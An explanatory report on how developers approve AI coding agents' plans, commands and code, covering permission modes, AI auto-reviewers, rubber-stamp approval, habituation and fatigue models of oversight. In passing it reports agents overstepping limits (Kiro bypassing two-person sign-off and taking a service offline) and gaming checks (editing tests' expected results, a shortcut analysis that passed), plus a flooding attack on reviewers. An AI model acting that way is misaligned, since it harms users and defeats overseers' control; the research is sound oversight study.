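# Human approval of AI coding agents: whether it reflects understanding, and how to measure supervision drift

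## Approval, understanding and oversight of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by editing files and running commands over many steps. With Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent, a developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing code, writes a change, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Use has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

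As the agent takes over writing code, the developer's work shifts towards supervision. At certain points the agent stops and needs a person's approval to continue. The record of each approval looks the same whether that person studied the request or only glanced at it.

### From instruction to merge

The first thing a developer may have to approve is a coding agent's plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands but normally doesn't edit the source code until the developer accepts a written plan. According to Anthropic, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed under automatic checks, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning. The developer can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Either form of approval determines both what the agent will build and how often it will ask for permission from then on.

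People have the most influence at the planning stage. When Anthropic classified the decisions in Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. So a plan for the account lock can be sensible and still leave the riskier choices open. Yet experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

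While a coding agent works, it shows the developer permission prompts, each requesting approval for one action, such as running the tests, installing a package or altering the customer database. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows the command `npm test` with the description "Run the test suite", and the developer can answer yes, no, or yes with a standing permission. These actions need a separate check because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code.

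The last thing to review is the code itself, which the agent may present as a diff or a pull request. A diff shows the lines added, removed or altered, while a pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before someone merges it into the main version. On GitHub a reviewer can comment, request changes or approve, and "approve" means that the changes are ready to merge. Administrators can require approval before merging. If they do, the developer who gave the Copilot agent its task cannot supply that approval, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so another reviewer must. Code review on GitHub also includes a permission prompt. Because automated workflows can have access to secrets, GitHub does not run them on the agent's pull request until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows".

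The same person may review code carefully but approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Of those 105, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful code reviewers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers at large. Still, they give little reason to assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully. The habit of inspecting diffs did seem to carry over to actions, as developers who inspected diffs more often were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

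### Allow rules and modes that skip the prompt

An agent that asked before every step would be nearly useless, so the products let people decide in advance. An allow rule is a standing permission for a kind of action. Claude Code also has ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block the action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad ban overrides a narrow permission. A developer can write an allow rule by hand or create one with a single keypress by answering "Yes, and don't ask again" when the agent asks to run a shell command. A rule saved this way normally applies to all later sessions in the same repository.

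How much a rule permits depends on its wording. A rule for `git log *` covers commands that display a project's history, while `git *` covers everything the version-control program git can do. A rule for anything beginning with `python` is wider still, because a Python script can do nearly anything a shell command can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. The figure was 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent.

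A permission mode sets the default for which actions need approval during a whole session. In Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode, the agent edits files in the working directory without asking, and the developer looks at the changes afterwards. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it skips almost every approval prompt. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments, yet a quarter of interactive sessions start in it.

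A developer's exposure depends on more than whether the agent asks for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically access, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to ask. A developer can turn off all approval prompts but keep the sandbox, so the agent never asks but still cannot reach the network.

More recently, the companies have begun using a second AI model to approve actions. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for most individual and team plans since August 2026, sends actions to a classifier that blocks those it labels dangerous. Codex has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would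 have interrupted a person under manual approval, but only three did with the automatic reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer's approval can also count towards the number required to merge code, if an administrator enables this.

Researchers studying approvals therefore first need to know who or what gave them. Codex's optional activity logs record whether each decision came from the user or from the configuration. Without a field like that, researchers might not notice that very few of the approvals in a log were human decisions.

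### What a yes can mean

In the narrowest sense, an approval is consent to an action, which is all the software needs. It can also mean that the approver accepts responsibility for the result. GitHub's rule against counting a requester's own approval makes the most sense under this second meaning, because the rule makes a second person responsible for the change.

An approval process can fail even when every formal condition seems to be met. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy built from 695 documented incidents, describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025. That access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally require, and the agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Kiro had the engineer's authority in the process although the engineer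 was no longer making the decision.

People may also take an approval as a sign of understanding, or comprehension, meaning that the approver can say what the action or change does, predict its effects and tell when it is wrong. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make understanding a condition of meaningful oversight, because an overseer's basic job is to detect failures. They treat human accountability as a further requirement that good oversight can support but not guarantee. Presumably accountability does not guarantee good oversight either, because naming someone as the owner of a change does not help them find its bugs.

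Manheim and Homewood add that a second review can make up for one reviewer's slip, but not for reviewers who lack the understanding to see that kind of failure. They also doubt that real-time oversight of AI code changes in complex systems can be meaningful, since even the active developers of such systems often don't know what a change will affect. That seems too pessimistic for a five-attempt account lock, but more plausible for a change that touches forty files.

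Trębacz and colleagues write that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired, or both. Anthropic suspects much the same because users approve 97% of permission prompts. Both accounts come from companies that build coding agents and were introducing automatic reviewers at the time. Users would also approve most prompts if agents mostly proposed sensible actions.

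### Cybernetic and epistemic oversight

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes two uses of language when one party delegates work to another. Cybernetic language coordinates action, as in "pass the salt", and succeeds when the world comes to match the words. Epistemic language coordinates understanding, as in an explanation of a proof, and succeeds when the words match the world and the hearer can check that they do. A yes-or-no request is cybernetic, so someone who understands nothing about the output can give the system the answer it needs every time. A regime that asks only for approval or rejection therefore cannot distinguish such a person from a careful one.

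Adding an explanation to an approval request does not automatically help. Lumbroso imagines an agent reporting that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That sentence could be a true account, or it could be a gloss that discourages further questions. To tell which, a reviewer needs the diff and a reason specific enough to test, for instance that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists. If the older version had been the right one, an honest agent would have given a different reason.

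For Lumbroso, the problem is approving something whose grounds nobody could retrieve, rather than the approval step itself. A one-word approval can follow real deliberation, provided the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. This leads to a definition of the rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning that the approver would have said yes whatever the request contained. Passive approval, which is approval without an evaluation that could have led to refusal, is much the same idea described from the approver's side.

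The main real-world case comes from criminal courts. Judges in Virginia saw a box on a cover sheet that recommended some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to prison, and they could follow or ignore it without giving a reason. An econometric study by Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than those of white defendants, a gap that no individual file could have shown. Lumbroso notes that the study does not establish that written reasons would have narrowed the gap, and concedes that an agent trained to win approval may fill a "rationale" field with text that only resembles one.

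The criterion is difficult to apply to human approvers. A developer may read a diff closely, find nothing wrong and click approve without commenting. An auditor could not distinguish that approval from one given without reading the diff. To tell whether an approval depended on the content, the auditor needs to know what the developer would have done with different content. A single approval doesn't show this, but a run of approvals and refusals across good and bad requests can.

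### Perceived, behavioral and effective oversight

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, who introduced the following terms in a study of programmers working with an agent, separate three things that the word "oversight" tends to run together:

- Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they checked. The researchers measured it by asking for ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
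- Behavioral oversight is the checking that an observer can see: inspecting code, going back to the requirements, running extra tests, questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether the person found the fault and fixed it.

None of these guarantees the next. The same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described long exchanges that stayed mindless because the replies amounted to "yes", "no" or a complaint that something did not work. A log of those exchanges would show plenty of activity. But a developer who checks a function by staring at it for four minutes, without touching the keyboard, leaves almost no trace of having done so.

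### Supervision drift

This report uses "supervision drift" as a working term for a decline over time in how well a person's approvals separate acceptable from unacceptable agent work, while the approval step stays in place. Machine-learning papers such as *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) use the same term for a change in the relation between data and labels.

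The definition depends on how well approvals separate good work from bad, which the approval rate does not measure. If a reviewer sees 1,000 requests in January, 100 of them bad, and refuses 80 of the bad ones and approves the rest, the approval rate is 92%. Suppose that by June it has risen to 99.2% on the same number of requests. The agent may have improved, so that only 10 requests were bad and the reviewer refused 8 of them. Supervision would then be as good as before, since the reviewer still refused 80% of the bad requests. But the approval rate would also be 99.2% if 100 requests were still bad and the reviewer refused only 8 of them, which would be drift.

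The approval step also has to remain. A developer who switches to auto mode has handed that step to a classifier, which is a different event, whether or not it is wise. Wang and colleagues describe the pattern that does fit, in which people withdraw from a supervisory role they still formally hold. Their example is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of his final trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Wang and colleagues say that approval checkpoints can become rubber stamps too, though they rely here on earlier research into how people check automated recommendations.

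Drift is a decline in oversight over time, so it does not include oversight that was poor from the start. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, paid testers met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% may be drift, but the testers let through about 83% of the early commands, before their oversight had time to decline. A test run only late in the session would have measured the 5% without showing whether the testers had ever done better.

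Drift is hard to distinguish from a justified decision to check less. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed often chose to check less because the stakes were low or the AI had done well so far, and this saved them time. Others noticed that they were checking less only after something broke. Even a deliberate choice may be unjustified. One participant knowingly checked less, thought it was bad practice, and called it a problem of discipline. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate. But Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often and interrupted the agent more often, so some of the checking may have moved outside the approval step.

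To distinguish a deliberate reduction in review from drift, a workable test is whether the person could have stated the reason beforehand and still properly reviews everything that reason doesn't cover. A developer who decides to approve documentation changes without reading them, but to read every database change, has openly chosen a narrower job. If a few months later the same developer misses faulty database changes more often than before, supervision has drifted, even if the original decision was sensible.

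## What an approval request shows and what it leaves out

A developer can read every word of a permission prompt and still be unable to judge the action. Suppose a coding agent is adding a feature that locks an account after five failed logins, and it asks to run the project's build script, which prepares the code to run. The prompt shows the command, `./build.sh`, and perhaps a description such as "Build the project". A sound decision depends on things that are not on the screen:

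- What the script does. The answer is in the script, and in any other scripts and packages it calls.
- Which files and services it touches. Some of this depends on the machine's settings, so even reading the script may not settle it.
- Whether the developer can undo it. That depends on backups, and on whether the script changes anything outside the machine.
- Whether the task requires it. To tell, the developer has to compare the command with the original request and the agent's plan.

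Most build scripts are harmless, so approving one is usually the right choice. But a developer who approves it for that reason alone would have approved a damaging script just as readily.

### Commands and their effects

This gap has also contributed to real accidents. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval request was among the causes. One involved `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains.

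Longer commands show more but are no easier to judge. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. It didn't show the one line of the file that would change.

People tend to report the worst failures, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often approval prompts mislead, but they give some idea of what can go wrong after a user approves a request. Among reports where the scope of the harm was clear, 42% involved harm outside the project. Among reports where it was clear whether the loss could be recovered, 40% involved permanent loss.

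In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that revealed little about their decisions.

### How developers judge a request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people decide whether to approve a request with so little information. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether a wider group recognized the same habits. Of these respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permissions.

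Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they skimmed. Some looked mainly at which file the request named (31.8%) or at the command or title (25.2%). About a fifth approved by default.

Most respondents also had rules of thumb. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, and about four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly limited access. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. These rules are sensible but hard to apply to `./build.sh`, which could read, write and delete files in a single run. Read-only access is also less safe than it sounds, because an agent could use it to get sensitive data, which 61.7% of respondents said they would never let an agent have.

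Some people in the interviews misjudged requests. One person approved an action, and the agent did something they didn't expect. The same person refused several requests while debugging and then couldn't tell whether the agent's workaround respected those refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too.

People may also overrate how much they understand. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what agents were doing, yet 62.6% had doubted that an agent was really doing what it claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. They were more confident about what they could see, such as output and changed files, than about how the agent made decisions or used data. Like the survey by Wu and colleagues, this study relies on volunteers' descriptions of themselves rather than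 observation of how they answer prompts.

### The gap between goal, plan and execution

A permission prompt is an especially poor guide to whether the task requires an action, because that depends on earlier decisions. Passi and Singh call this the "goal-plan-execution gap" in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. The user supplies a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan and carries out the plan with its tools. The agent may misread the goal, build a wrong assumption into the plan, or change course when a step fails. A permission prompt shows one step of the execution, so a developer can reasonably approve that step without noticing that the agent misunderstood the goal.

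Their main example comes from a computational biology lab that was testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the result fell within the range the lab counted as correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Someone approving its commands one at a time would presumably have seen only ordinary data analysis.

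These few cases come from one lab, so they don't show how common such shortcuts are. Showing people everything isn't practical either. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

### Diffs, summaries and passing tests

A diff is more informative than a command, but it leaves out unchanged code that depends on the changes. A diff for the account lock might show the code that increases the count of failed logins, but it wouldn't show the password-reset page, which should reset that count, if the agent hadn't changed that page. Diffs also normally leave out files outside the project and files that version control is set to ignore, which Zhong and colleagues note are often the sensitive ones. If the build script altered the developer's personal settings, the diff wouldn't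 show it.

Approval requests are harder to assess when the change is large. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review, and many split tasks into small pieces partly to keep the changes manageable. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that agents' larger pull requests are less likely to be merged. Reviewers may be rejecting what they can't follow, or larger changes may contain more mistakes.

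Reviewers may be tempted to read the agent's summary instead of a long diff, and the two usually match. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their diffs. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches in only 1.7% of pull requests, such as descriptions of changes that the agent never made. Those pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge.

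But similarity is a weak test of what an approver needs. A summary could accurately describe 39 changed files and omit the one that matters. *Code Change Characteristics* acknowledges that similarity scores may miss factual errors. It also found that agents tended to string together their notes on individual steps rather than explain the change as a whole. An agent's explanation of its reasons can be wrong even when its description of the code is right. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that this happened about 10% of the time, and said the agent sounded very confident anyway.

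Some of those developers also took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. Passing tests show that the program ran and gave the expected results, but only in the cases someone thought to test. For example, a test that enters five wrong passwords and checks that the account is locked will pass even if a successful login never resets the count of failed attempts. If the agent also wrote the tests, any misunderstanding of the task may affect both the code and the tests. In a few of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent changed a test's expected result instead of fixing the code.

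### Ways of presenting an agent's steps

Many agents also produce a trace, a step-by-step record of their actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, searched the web rather than writing code.

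The first study used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Flowchart drew the agent's steps as a diagram. Citation gave a written account with links to screenshots. Specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with Flowchart, 52% with Citation and 65% with Specification. They took almost nine minutes per task with Specification and six and a half with the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may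 explain part of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why they did worst with Flowchart, the display that emphasized process.

In the third study, the researchers linked the Specification checklist to the full trace and compared this version with the original display. Each person judged two right and two wrong answers with each version. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. Correct rejections took 230 seconds on average with the linked version and 271 with the original.

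The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from people no longer rejecting right answers, and that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 out of 7 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were so few participants. Still, the new display seems to have improved perceived oversight without changing effective oversight.

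The checklist may have contributed. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark. People could look things up in a browser, but the most prominent evidence on the screen was the agent's account of its work.

### Showing effects before approval

An approval screen can instead draw on a separate record of what the agent did. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, though sometimes this was clear only from earlier steps. For example, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contained raw invoice data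 and the user had allowed only totals.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
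| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing information, though people then took more than twice as long to decide. Also stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but it may have made no difference, since the plausible range after adjustment ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

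People could do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rarer and approving becomes a habit. The experiment also used only correct statements of effect, whereas the software meant to generate them detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested what people do when a statement is wrong, but the misleading check marks in the trace study are a reason for concern.

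Software can show the actual effects of file changes instead of predicting them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets a command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After running the build script, the developer would see which files it had created, changed or deleted, and could discard all the changes. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held back the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user.

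Those tests don't show whether a person would have spotted the three bad changes. YoloFS also can't undo a script's reading of a secret, so it requires permission before sensitive reads. It doesn't cover outside services either, such as a live customer database. For such cases, Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should at least show whether the user can reverse an action, and how. They based this suggestion on their interviews and haven't tested it.

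### Asking only when it matters

Another proposal is to prompt people only for important decisions. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. Their agent, Hedwig, scores each proposed action on features such as the size of the diff, how much of the project it could affect, and whether the developer has approved similar actions before. Depending on the score, it goes ahead silently, goes ahead but flags the action for later review, or stops to ask.

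No user study has tested Hedwig yet. Shukla and colleagues gave it invented approval histories for a cautious and a permissive developer and ran it once on two small coding tasks. Another AI model decided which of the 11 edits needed a check-in. For the cautious developer, Hedwig checked in on all four edits that needed it and on two that didn't. Claude Code, working from written instructions, checked in on two of the four. For the permissive developer, no check-ins were necessary, but Hedwig still made four. Hedwig doesn't yet take into account whether a change is reversible.

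A more basic problem is that Hedwig learns from approvals. In one example, five approvals of changes to a file make it less likely to ask about that file again. If those approvals were passive, Hedwig would be treating inattention as trust. Salerno and colleagues warn about this kind of design because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, but that helps only if such records can distinguish careful from careless review.

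In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group set rules in advance for consequences such as spending money or deleting something. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for people who decided on each action individually, but the share of overreaching actions it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower.

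The rules themselves were rarely the problem. For 114 of the 140 rules, participants chose "ask", which put off the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted. The groups' permission systems differed in several ways, so Yan can't tell which feature caused the difference in results. But having fewer prompts evidently wasn't enough to make people refuse the ones they should have.

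## Why people check less as an agent seems more competent

People can slip into passive approval for several reasons. They get used to repeated prompts, a reliable agent seems not to need watching, other work takes their attention, and they get tired or lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work. Developers may also deliberately check less because the agent has done well so far and their time is valuable.

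Only some of the decline in checking depends on how capable the developer believes the agent to be. A developer can get tired of prompts even from an agent they distrust. The different causes also need different remedies, since rest may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who no longer understands the code.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is a decline in response to something a person meets repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) looked for it by scanning people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with more. But a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision.

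Several of the same researchers followed the effect over five consecutive days in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements as they viewed each warning four times a day, among pictures of ordinary software. Some of those pictures were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from general tiredness. Participants' eyes settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

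Their second experiment measured decisions. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three Android apps from an app store. The researchers had built the store but told the students they had no connection with it. Before installing an app, the students saw which permissions it requested. They had been told to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on the list.

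The students met fewer than five of these warnings a day on average. Even so, the share of seemingly risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 55% when the warnings always had the same design. It fell from 87% to 76% in a second group that saw the design keep changing. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the gap is good evidence that a familiar display weakens refusals. Habituation may not explain the whole decline, though. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning weren't harmed, and some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter.

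A coding agent's permission prompts also keep the same layout while the command inside changes, and nearly every earlier prompt was harmless. Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more of agents' work as they gained experience, although justified trust could also explain the increase.

### Complacency and divided attention

Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system that seems reliable. Unlike habituation, which can happen whether or not the agent is any good, complacency depends on the agent's record. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in automated industrial plants, where operators watched machines do work that they had once done by hand. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

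Bainbridge argued from other people's research rather than a new experiment, citing vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Rare faults are also harder to catch because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears (the low-prevalence effect). Plant managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

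Bainbridge also doubted that people could, even in principle, check an automatic system's decisions. A company installs such a system because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. In real time, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This problem applies to approving an agent's commands as they come up, but less to reviewing finished code, which a developer can test and study for as long as necessary.

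In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They also reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and explained both by how people allocate attention.

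Complacency and automation bias look different in practice. Suppose an agent has written the account lock but left out the code that resets the count of failed logins after a successful one. A complacent developer doesn't open the diff, while a developer with automation bias may open it, notice that nothing resets the count, and assume that the agent had a reason. Making people open the diff would help only the complacent developer.

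Coding agents make divided attention almost unavoidable, because much of their appeal is that developers can do something else while the agents run. A prompt that arrives during that other work gets only the attention left over. Even within the task, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, users have to pursue their own goal with the agent while judging whether each of its steps is accurate, safe and appropriate.

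### Fatigue and the reviewer's capacity

Unlike habituation, fatigue doesn't depend on requests being similar, because each review leaves less attention for the next. Fatigue and habituation are hard to tell apart outside a laboratory. Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, and they may have been tired, habituated or both.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of what fatigue could do to an approval system. It works as follows:

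1. A guard, which is software that screens the agent's actions, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard escalates it, meaning that it asks a human reviewer. A lower threshold produces more requests.
3. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until the chance reaches 20%.
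4. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never asked about it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Turan counts both kinds of failure at each threshold.

In symbols, the reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews with capacity C is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is fully reliable at the 25th review, 80% reliable at the 35th, and 20% reliable from the 65th on.

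Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. At every capacity, the safest policy was to escalate some of the actions and let the rest go ahead:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
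| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions makes about the last 60 decisions at their lowest reliability. If the guard instead lets through the 45 lowest-scoring actions, it wrongly clears some dangerous ones, but the reviewer is fresher when they reach the others.

The trade-off also applies to single requests. Once the reviewer is past capacity, one more review lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by two percentage points. If 20 dangerous actions are still to come before the reviewer's reliability reaches its minimum, the reviewer will catch 0.4 fewer of them on average. The extra review is therefore worthwhile only if it has a better than 40% chance of catching a dangerous action.

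The same assumption makes a reviewer vulnerable to flooding, in which an attacker hides one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, with a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when hidden among only 50 routine actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

No human reviewers took part in Turan's study. Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous, and simulated the reviewers' fatigue. To estimate how much reviewers disagree about risk, Turan had an AI model play three characters with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

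The conclusion depends heavily on the fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. Escalating almost everything came out best in a separate analysis of the same actions, which assumed that the reviewer never made mistakes and that missing a danger was far worse than interrupting. The curve also leaves out rest, although Vance and colleagues found that people's responses to warnings partly recovered after a break. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, a far higher share than a developer would normally see. More escalation can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but nobody can yet use the model to set a daily limit for a real developer.

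### The case for checking less

A developer may also have good reasons to check less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming a diff as a decision that weighs the effort of review against the harm from a missed defect. If that harm feels remote, a shallow review can be the rational choice even for a developer who means to be careful. The book cites studies in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Checking AI output already takes a substantial share of developers' time, according to Wu and colleagues.

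The reasoning fits into one inequality. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains a fault, d is the chance that checking would find it, L is the loss if the fault gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

The developer doesn't know p but can estimate it from the agent's record. Suppose the developer starts by treating every fault rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n clean results in a row, the expected fault rate is 1/(n + 2), which is 10% after 8 clean results and 1% after 98.

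Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and finds half of all faults. The table shows how many minutes of later trouble one check saves on average.

| Loss if a fault gets through | Saving per check after 8 clean results | Saving per check after 98 clean results | Clean results needed before checking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 18 |
| 6,000 minutes | 300 minutes | 30 minutes | 998 |

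For work that would take two hours to repair, the developer can reasonably stop checking after 18 clean results. For work that would take 100 hours, the 3-minute check is still well worth doing after 98. The same track record can therefore justify skipping checks on work that is quick to repair but not on work that is slow to repair.

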